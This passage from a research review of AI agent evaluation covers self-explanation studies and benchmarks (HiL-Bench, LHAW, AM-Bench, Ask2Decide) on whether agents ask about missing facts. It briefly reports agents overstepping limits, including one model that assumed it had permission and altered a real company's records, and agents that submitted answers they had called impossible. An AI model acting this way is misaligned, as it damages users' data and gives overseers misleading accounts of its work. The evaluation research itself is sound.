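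where *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is its accuracy with it. An increase from 80% to 85%, for example, is a gain of 25%. The explanations of every model helped, with gains from 11 to 37%.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

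In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also found that explanations helped. This time the questions were yes-or-no general knowledge questions, and people as well as language models made the predictions. The weaker of two language-model judges improved by about 31 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. The gains also depended on how the researchers had changed the question.

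Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit. They searched mostly real user conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. The explanations that two Qwen models gave without special training did not help any of five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. With the original prompt, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and it wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. But it chose the show in all 30 responses when the show was first on the list and in only four of 30 when it was last.

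The same two models were also poor at yes-or-no predictions about their own answers. The researchers planted a hint in a prompt and asked the model whether removing it would change its answer. Qwen3-8B nearly always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no, whether or not the hint had mattered. Plunkett and colleagues, and later Karvonen and colleagues, found that training can improve such self-reports.

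The choice of cases probably explains much of the disagreement. A prediction about a patient depends on a few named features, so an explanation that identifies which ones mattered is directly useful when one of them changes. Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising behaviour, so a conventional explanation was likely to be wrong. Their observers also saw the whole conversation, and the stronger ones could already predict a good deal from it.

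Explanations can also help an observer predict a model's answers without revealing anything particular to that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three models answer questions about a passage. When an observer saw a model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of the model's answers to other questions that the observer predicted exactly rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. An explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. Llama's reasoning raised the share by 24 points for Llama's own answers, but it also raised it by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help with predicting any model's answers.

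Mayne and colleagues made a similar check in 2026 by swapping in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the difference was consistent across five model families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained pairs of models on identical data about one of them.

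An observer may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new examples. On several datasets, these observers scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so an observer that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. The observers had evidently reproduced many of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation. When the researchers replaced the label names with codes, the observers scored best with an "explanation" that only stated which code stood for which label.

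### Other reasons for a wrong prediction

A model with good self-knowledge can still mispredict its own decisions if those decisions are unstable. In their 2025 study, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways and retested the proposals that had failed to flip Llama 3.3 70B's answer. Under every wording, 91% of them still failed, so instability explained little of the failure. The 2026 study also calculated the highest gain possible for an observer that always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B this was 78%, and the actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

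A model that is bad at a task can also appear not to know what its decisions depend on. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a problem about the weight of a box of sweets, which it correctly answered as 16 pounds. They then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It needed to change the initial weight from 2 pounds to 3.5, but it changed it to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved the new problem, it answered 26. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes like these can fail the test even if it understands its own decisions well.

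To rule out a similar problem in the tabular tasks, Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models could tell which of four cases was closest to a given one. Some could not do so reliably, but o3 was right every time, so its poor proposals were not due to bad arithmetic. They also read 30 reasoning samples from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found that it never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict itself raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

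When asked what it would do, an agent might also answer with what it should do. If asked whether it would delete a database that the billing program still uses, it may say no because that is plainly the right answer. A tester can separate the two by asking one fresh copy of the model what the right action is, asking another what it would do, and having a third carry out the task.

### Longer tasks

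All these tests are easier than the problem an agent faces at work. The tester supplies the relevant facts, and in SAFE the prompt even offers the inspection and states its cost. Tafveez acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model notices that information is missing. An agent could correctly predict its response to every line in the connection log and still never consider that a program might connect only once a month.

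Most of the tests also concern a single answer. In a long task, changing the log may lead the agent to run different commands, and within a few steps the two runs may have little in common. The tester can still check whether each run ended in a deletion, but it is harder to tell which of the later differences mattered.

Repetition also becomes expensive. Karvonen and colleagues tried five to 15 edits for each behaviour, with 30 responses per edit, for a total of 150 to 450 responses. This cost only a dollar or two for short conversations, but hundreds of overnight database moves would cost far more. The moves would also have to take place on simulated servers, and an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

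Finally, a model can correctly predict its own bad decision. An agent passes the test when it says it would delete the old copy even if the billing program needed it, and then deletes it in that case.

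## Testing agents with requests that leave out a needed fact

To test whether an agent notices that a fact is missing, researchers take a task it can already do, remove a fact it needs, and see whether it asks. Building such a test usually takes four steps:

1. Choose a task that agents complete reliably when the request is complete.
2. Remove a fact from the request, make it vague, or add something that contradicts it.
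3. Confirm that agents now fail without the fact and succeed once they have it.
4. Give the agent someone to ask, usually a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the person answering.

For the database move, the complete request might include a sentence saying that the billing program will read the old copy until Friday, so the agent must keep it until then. The researchers delete that sentence, and they also have to remove the billing program from the connection log, or the agent could learn about it without asking.

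The third step checks that agents fail without the fact and pass with it. If agents can pass without the fact, one that guesses will score as well as one that asks. If they still fail when they have it, the test measures how hard the task is.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks that leave out needed facts. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent fixes real issues in large codebases, and half from BIRD, where it answers a question by writing a database query. The researchers chose tasks that top models solved about 85% of the time with full information.

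Trained annotators then put three to five gaps into each task, for a total of 1,131 gaps. In 42% of them, information is missing, such as in a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

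Every gap had to meet seven criteria:

- **Realism:** It could plausibly come up in real work.
- **Criticality:** The agent can't complete the task correctly without resolving it.
- **Objectivity:** It has a single, exact answer.
- **Vast search space:** The agent can't get the answer by guessing or by trying many possibilities.
- **Independence:** The answer to one gap doesn't reveal the answer to another.
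- **No contamination:** The answer doesn't appear anywhere the agent can look.
- **Not contrived:** It arises from the existing task, and isn't a new requirement that no reasonable engineer would think of.

The fourth criterion rules out common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer would guess them. Human auditors reviewed each task in five or six rounds. The researchers also required that reference models pass a task no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and that at least one model pass close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

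The agent asks its questions through a tool run by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. If a question asks about a fact missing from the request, the tool returns that fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A broad question that covers two missing facts gets at most one answer. Judged against human labels, the tool recognised 91% of the relevant questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant.

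Many of the gaps appear only as the work proceeds. A request for schools with a high overall rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. To check that the gaps were hidden until then, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without tools to inspect the databases, and the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that lists its questions before starting work would therefore miss most of these gaps, although the designers deliberately put them where an agent would find them only by doing the work.

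### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench's main score, Ask-F1, combines the precision and recall of the agent's questions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps asked about / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of the gaps by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of its 50 questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

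However, the formula can rank agents strangely. An agent that asks one relevant question about the same task and then stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so its Ask-F1 is 33%, but it will fail the task because it has left four gaps open. An agent that finds all five gaps with 50 questions scores only 18%, though it is the only one of the three that could pass. Which agent a user would prefer depends on how tiresome the questions are and how much harm a wrong result would do. Ask-F1 includes neither, so it doesn't reflect that losing the billing data in a database move is worse than answering 50 questions.

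### Results from April 2026

The April 2026 paper tested four models. In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
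| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates understate how often the models noticed gaps, because missing one gap fails the task. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, about the rate for Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. If the chances are independent, the agent will find all four in only 14% of attempts, and it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Opus 4.6's actual pass rate of 39%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, but it actually passed 17%, so the gaps it found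 were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

Ask-F1 and the pass rate also rank different models first. On the coding tasks, Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of the four models but the lowest Ask-F1.

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures and concluded that each model family fails in its own way. The two GPT models seldom asked questions, averaging between one and two per task. More than half of their questions were relevant, but they usually acted on a false assumption without noticing that information was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" as a measure of stable economic conditions, even though the task's documentation stated that the column did not exist in the production database.

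Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Being able to ask questions also changed how it failed. When it had nobody to ask, its tool-use failures most often happened because it never ran the crucial command. When it could ask someone, it had fewer tool-use failures, and in most of them it ran the wrong command.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored far more than the other models, using up to five times as many tokens. Trinh and colleagues describe it as able to detect uncertainty but not to resolve it, because it sometimes wrote that it was stuck or that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. In one category, they report this for 45% of its failures when it had nobody to ask and 40% when it could ask, but each figure is based on only 20 failures.

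The claim about model families is also broader than the evidence, since the study tested two GPT models and only one model each from Anthropic and Google.

### Newer scores

Models have improved a great deal since April. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. The margins of error are more than four points, so it isn't clear which of the three is best. GPT-5.4 scored 9.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. The scores are unlabelled, but they are consistent with the percentage of all 300 tasks passed in three attempts.

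Some of the increase since April may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard, compared with about 24 in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 35.3, compared with about 20. But scores have also improved a lot within the leaderboard, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.0.

The ranking doesn't show how much of this improvement comes from asking better questions, because it gives only one score per model and the models have also become better programmers. According to Scale Labs, by October the top models were solving about 99% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose predecessor was the source of HiL-Bench's coding tasks. Two thirds of HiL-Bench's tasks are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Even so, a model can't pass many of these tasks without getting the missing answers, so the paper's statement that no frontier model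 recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date.

### Removing facts automatically

Human annotators and auditors make HiL-Bench's gaps realistic, but they are slow and expensive. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated the process. A language model divides a request into pieces of information and rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and for how easily an agent could guess it. The pieces are then ranked by

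priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the database move, the address of the new server would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of the database would score 0 if the old server held only one database, because the agent could easily work it out.

The model can then delete a piece or replace it with vague words such as "the file" or a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". Vague wording can be harder for agents than a deletion, because they often make a confident, wrong assumption about what "the file" means, while a missing detail may be easier to notice.

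Pu and colleagues did not rely on the model's ratings alone. They ran agents several times on each shortened request and sorted the requests by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical:** Every run fails.
- **Divergent:** Some runs succeed, and the results vary.
- **Benign:** Every run succeeds.
- **New task:** Every run produces the same result, which fails the original test but correctly answers the shortened request.

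A request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a new task if the ages are removed, because "find all users" is a complete request. The researchers discarded requests that had become new tasks. In a set of simulated office tasks, they produced 233 shortened requests, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Agents could succeed at least some of the time without the missing information on the divergent and benign requests, which made up about 30% of the total.

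These categories depend on how well the agents guess. If they always pick the right server, removing its address from the request counts as benign, even though moving customer data to the wrong server would be a disaster. So a benign gap can still involve a decision-critical assumption.

The test has 285 shortened requests, including 100 that require an agent to choose and use the right software tools. On those 100, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47% without help and 78% when it could question a simulated user. It had passed all the original tasks, but the researchers had selected tasks that it and two other models could do.

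GPT-5.2 asked questions most often. On the 100 coding requests, it asked in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. The other three models tested on these requests asked in at most 12% of runs and gained at most four percentage points. Pu and colleagues also calculate the gain per question, which was lowest for GPT-5.2 on the tool-use and office tasks. GPT-5.2 may not have asked too many questions, though, because later questions can be worth asking even if they help less than the first.

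The researchers also varied how busy the user was. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting for questions, was working but available, or was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a failure. It asked 266, 241 and 124 questions respectively over 300 runs. The simulated user's answers improved its score for partial progress by 25.6 points when the user was waiting and 16.7 when the user was busy. Asking less than half as many questions therefore lost it about a third of the benefit. It asked questions at the highest rate about outcome-critical gaps when the user was waiting (0.99 per run) and at the lowest rate about benign gaps when the user was busy (0.22), which suggests that the model could partly distinguish which gaps mattered.

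### Shortening the whole request

The earlier *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a cruder method, in which GPT-4o turned 500 real software issues into short, vague summaries. It compared how often six models solved the issues when given the complete text, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user they had to question. All six did better when they questioned the user than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 then reached about 80% of their success rate with the complete issues.

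Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they got a similar amount of information and solved a similar share of issues. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they couldn't find. Llama 3.1 70B asked general questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and got little information.

A summary removes many details at once, including code and error messages that people who write vague issues often include. It also doesn't always remove something the agent needs. Models could solve some issues from the summary alone, perhaps because they were good at programming or had seen the solution in training.

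### Goals, context and limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of missing information: the goal, the context needed to reach it, and the constraints on what the agent may do. Each of its 48 tasks has seven versions. One is complete, and in each of the other six, one kind of information is ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary of it.

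The researchers recorded whether the agent finished the original task and, separately, whether it obeyed the original constraints. Nobody answered the agent's questions. The table shows the results for complete requests and for requests with missing information, averaged over five models and four harnesses (the software that runs the model).

| Request | Asked a question | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
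|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked least often when the constraints were missing, probably because they could finish the work without them. An agent soon gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can open files without knowing they are off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same kind of mistake when it assumed it had permission and altered a real company's records.

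The zero in the last row is partly a result of the scoring, which required agents to obey rules that nobody had told them. Some of those rules would be hard to anticipate, so a reasonable person might have broken them too. The low completion rate for missing goals also needs careful interpretation, because an agent that sensibly stopped to ask never got a reply and so could not finish.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to agents' questions would have helped by assigning each run in which the agent asked a question the average result for the complete request. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because few agents had asked about them.

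### Whether the harness changes how often an agent asks

Huang and colleagues ran every model in every harness to compare their effects. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests, while the averages for the other three harnesses ranged from 8.5% to 10.7%. So the harness can make a large difference, but almost all of that difference came from NullClaw. Without NullClaw, the harness averages had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the model averages.

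The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often with NullClaw (10.5%) than with OpenClaw (19.4%). A developer therefore can't assume that a model will ask about as often in one harness as it did in another. Nearly all the entries on the HiL-Bench leaderboard use the same harness, which makes the comparison fairer but provides little evidence of how the models would behave in other harnesses.

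NullClaw raised the rate of questions by 17.0 percentage points on incomplete requests and 6.3 points on complete ones, compared with the average of the other harnesses. Agents getting better at recognising gaps therefore does not fully explain the increase.

### When every gap matters

The four tests differ in whether a gap has to matter and whether the researchers also measured questions about complete requests.

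| Test | How facts are removed | Must every gap block the task? | Who answers | Questions on complete requests measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | People edit the request and the working materials | Yes | A model that matches questions to gaps | No |
| LHAW | A model deletes pieces of the request | No | A simulated user | No |
| Ambig-SWE | A model summarises the request | No | A simulated user | Yes |
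| AM-Bench | A model drafts changes and researchers review them | No | Nobody | Yes |

Every gap in HiL-Bench blocks the task, so the test measures whether an agent notices gaps but not whether it can rank them by importance. Irrelevant questions lower the agent's precision, which gives it some reason to ignore trivia. But all the gaps count equally, so an agent gets no extra credit for asking first about the one that could do the most damage. LHAW is better in this respect because it mixes critical and benign gaps, and some other tests also include facts that don't matter alongside those that do.

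HiL-Bench's criteria would also exclude the most important assumption in the database move, that no other program reads the old copy. This is a yes-or-no matter, so an agent could guess correctly, or it could keep the copy to be safe and never ask. Excluding such questions is reasonable because lucky guesses would make the scores harder to interpret. However, an agent is likely to leave an assumption unchecked when it is probably true, even if being wrong would do serious damage. A model could do well on HiL-Bench by recognizing when it lacks a value that it can't invent, and still never check a plausible assumption.

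### Needless questions

A test in which every request has a gap can be misleading, because an agent that always asks a question is never wrong to ask. In one Ambig-SWE experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model a mixture of complete and shortened issues and told it that asking questions was critical to success. Llama 3.1 70B asked about 94% of the shortened issues and Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 82%, so Llama would have looked better on a test with only shortened issues. But Llama also asked about 93% of the complete issues, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4.

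The wording of the instructions mattered too. When the prompt said only that the model could ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt said. These models are now old. The researchers also counted only questions in the first three turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about gaps that appear later.

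Other tests measure needless questions in more detail. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often a model asks about vague requests, how often it answers clear ones without asking, and how often it keeps asking after it has everything it needs. *CLEAT* (2026) compares several methods on the same set of vague and clear requests. Some methods asked about vague requests at similar rates but differed substantially in how often they correctly decided whether to ask.

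Recent models still ask many questions they don't need to. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all tasks and models, the agents asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably reasonable, because users sometimes asked to review an action before the agent took it.

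Asking about an omitted requirement didn't guarantee that an agent would meet it. On the information tasks, agents asked about one 33 times and met it in only 10 of those cases, partly because the simulated users limited what they would reveal.

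## Scoring whether an agent finds the facts that change its decision

HiL-Bench gives an agent equal credit for every gap it asks about. To tell whether an agent looks for the most important gaps, a tester needs to know how much each missing fact matters. For some planning problems, the tester can calculate this with a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a mathematically stated problem. Tang and colleagues used a solver to build Ask2Decide, a benchmark from November 2026 with 43 tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling aircraft landings.

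### How Ask2Decide works

Each task involves an agent, an operator and a judge. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. It can question the operator, use a solver and submit plans. The operator, a person or a simulated user, knows facts about the day that are missing from both the request and the records. For example, a truck may have broken down that morning, or a carer's certificate may have lapsed although the records still list it. The judge is a program that scores each plan against the true facts and never shows the agent the score.

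The operator can send up to 15 messages. It answers only questions about specific objects, such as a particular vehicle, so the agent can't learn everything by asking "any other constraints?" The agent knows its first plan will count, so it has a reason to ask questions before planning. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. The regret of not knowing a fact is the lowest loss the agent can guarantee without knowing whether the fact holds, which is the minimax regret rule applied to one fact. Suppose the shortest route is 100 kilometres but uses a road that may be closed, and the shortest route that avoids the road is 110 kilometres. The agent risks a loss of 1 if it uses the road, but a loss of at most 0.1 if it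 avoids the road, because it drives at most 10% further than necessary. The regret of not knowing whether the road is open is therefore 0.1.

Many of the facts that change the best plan have a twin, a similarly worded fact about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. If an agent learns twins as often as facts that change the best plan, it probably isn't working out what its plan depends on. The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, of which 131 change the best plan and 95 are twins.

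### A ride service and a candy blend

In the dial-a-ride task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The regret of not knowing a fact depends on what else the agent knows:

| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if the agent knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
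| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has only the records has good reason to ask about vehicle 1, because even its safest plan could be 35% worse than the best one. But once it knows the other facts, one plan comes within 0.7% of the best whichever time vehicle 1 has to be back. The ride limit matters only when the other facts also hold, so an agent that tested one change at a time from the records would miss it, just as it would miss the incomplete backup in the database move. The return time of vehicle 2 is a twin, since the same plan is best with or without it.

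In the candy-blending task, the best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, and $5,110 if maltose were. The best blend is the same at either glucose syrup price, so an agent that knows the other facts gains nothing by learning that price, and the regret is zero. The maltose price does change the best blend. Its regret is 0.093, which means an agent that didn't know the price could still keep its loss to 9.3%. Most of the $2,310 fall in profit is therefore unavoidable.

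Regret can understate a danger when the agent has a safe option. In the database move, keeping the old copy loses the user at most 20 points out of 100, so the regret of not knowing whether another program reads the copy is only 0.2 on Ask2Decide's scale. That figure assumes the agent keeps the copy, and an agent that deletes it without considering the question could lose far more. Like the flip test, regret also doesn't account for probability.

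### What the agents found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator. They also ran each task with all the hidden facts given at the start, to separate poor questions from poor planning. The table shows the average loss in each case.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss of last plan | Loss with all facts given |
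|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, 5 to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58 to 98% of first plans when they had to ask for them. Missing information therefore caused more failures than poor planning did. The difference between a model's loss when it had to ask and its loss when it had all the facts measures the effect of missing information, but it is a poor way to rank models. It is 0.56 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.57 for GPT-6.1 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Sol planned better both with and without the facts. Missing facts had less room to increase DeepSeek's loss because it often planned badly even when it had them.

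The models were only slightly more likely to learn facts that mattered than facts that didn't. The next table shows the share of facts each model learned before submitting its first plan. The large tasks are 17 problems with many named objects, such as flights, ships or clients.

| Model | All tasks: facts that matter | All tasks: twins | Large tasks: facts that matter | Large tasks: twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
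| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | – | – |

Some of these facts came up without the agent asking, so Tang and colleagues also did a second count, limited to facts the agent had asked about. The three models that regularly asked questions still favoured facts that mattered by only 5 to 12 percentage points across all tasks, and showed no consistent preference on the large tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on the large tasks, so its problem there was not a reluctance to ask. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

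Using twins also means judging questions in hindsight. Before asking, the agent doesn't know that vehicle 2 is due back at 10:40. If the answer might have been 9:00, asking was reasonable, so even a very good agent would learn some twins. But the agents had a solver, so they could have worked out how early each vehicle would have to return to change the best plan, and asked first about the vehicle with the least time to spare. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that uses a solver to rank its questions by regret.

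### Why the first plan has its own score

When an operator rejects a plan, the agent learns that something is wrong, even if it never asked a useful question. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. The losses of the other three models ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 for the first plan and from 0.42 to 0.45 for the last. These three would look about equally good at finding out what they needed if they were judged only on their last plans.

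If a dispatcher reviews every plan before any driver leaves, the last plan may be a better measure of the agent's usefulness. But the database move should be scored on the first plan, because nobody can reject a deletion after it has happened.

### How people answer an agent

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the smaller tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent. The participants were not experts in scheduling or logistics, so an app showed them the hidden facts, checked each plan and offered hints about which fact a question was about.

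After a wrong plan, people withheld the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated user, a language model given the same facts and rules, withheld it in 7%. The rule against answering general questions may have made people share less than they would at work, but the simulated user had to follow that rule too.

Code reviewers are often just as terse. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear explanation in 67.9% of a sample of rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The figure was 62.4% for changes written by people, so AI authorship alone does not account for the missing explanations.

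The choice of operator changed the agent's results. With people, 32.9% of first plans and 7.6% of last plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 48.5% and 6.1% with the ordinary simulated user. The simulated user therefore made the agent look worse at the start and slightly better at the end, although the difference between the last plans could be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build CalOp, the calibrated simulated operator in their main tests. A program first picks a type of reply at random, at rates taken from some of the human participants. For example, it may reject the plan without an explanation, or give one fact in a few words. A language model then selects the facts the agent asked about, and a second call to the model writes the reply. CalOp withheld the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans. Across 11 measures of how operators reply,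 CalOp differed from people about half as much, on average, as the ordinary simulated user did. About 1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented.

CalOp may still make asking look harder than it is with people. Tang and colleagues checked that it led to similar final plans, but the benchmark mainly scores first plans. In a separate comparison on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was impossible to carry out on 16 tasks with CalOp and 14 with the ordinary simulated user. On nearly the same tasks, there had been fewer such failures with people than with the ordinary simulated user, so CalOp appears to have moved this score away from the results with people. This evidence is weak because the gap is only two tasks and the conditions of the two comparisons differed. The main finding doesn't depend on CalOp. With human operators, 32.9% of first plans were impossible to carry out when the agent had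 to ask, compared with 6.3% when it had all the facts.

### What this means for tests with simulated users

Other researchers have found similar problems in customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give more information at the start and complain less.

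Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it does with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated user, then had people take the user's role in some of them. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. The gap was partly inevitable, because any error in an estimate of zero has to be an underestimate. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with American participants. In another experiment with the same agent, replacing the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

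A test with a simulated user therefore measures how well an agent works with that particular user. HiL-Bench is an extreme case, because its answering tool returns the complete fact whenever a question matches. Doing well on it shows that an agent can ask good questions, but not that it can cope with someone who says only "that's wrong".

Checking whether a simulated user is realistic is also difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or favouring a particular agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six of them. Simulated users told to accept broken work even got higher combined scores on these checks than normal ones did. The researchers' own checks caught all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

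A simulated user can resemble people on average and still misrepresent individuals. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes simulated users trained as practice partners for agents. One scored 92.4 out of 100 for how closely its disclosure of information matched people's. This score compares averages across many conversations, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that this type of measure can miss a simulated user that pursues the wrong goal or ignores a constraint.

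Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. For tests of assumptions, it would be sensible to include some people who reject a plan without saying why.

### Scoring a list of assumptions

A tester can use the same regrets to score a list of assumptions. Suppose an agent planning deliveries lists ten assumptions. Three false assumptions would change the best plan, and the agent lists two of them:

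| False assumption that matters | Regret | On the agent's list? | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 is free until noon. | 0.6 | Yes | Driver 2 is free until noon. |
| The north bridge is open. | 0.3 | No | The south bridge is open. |
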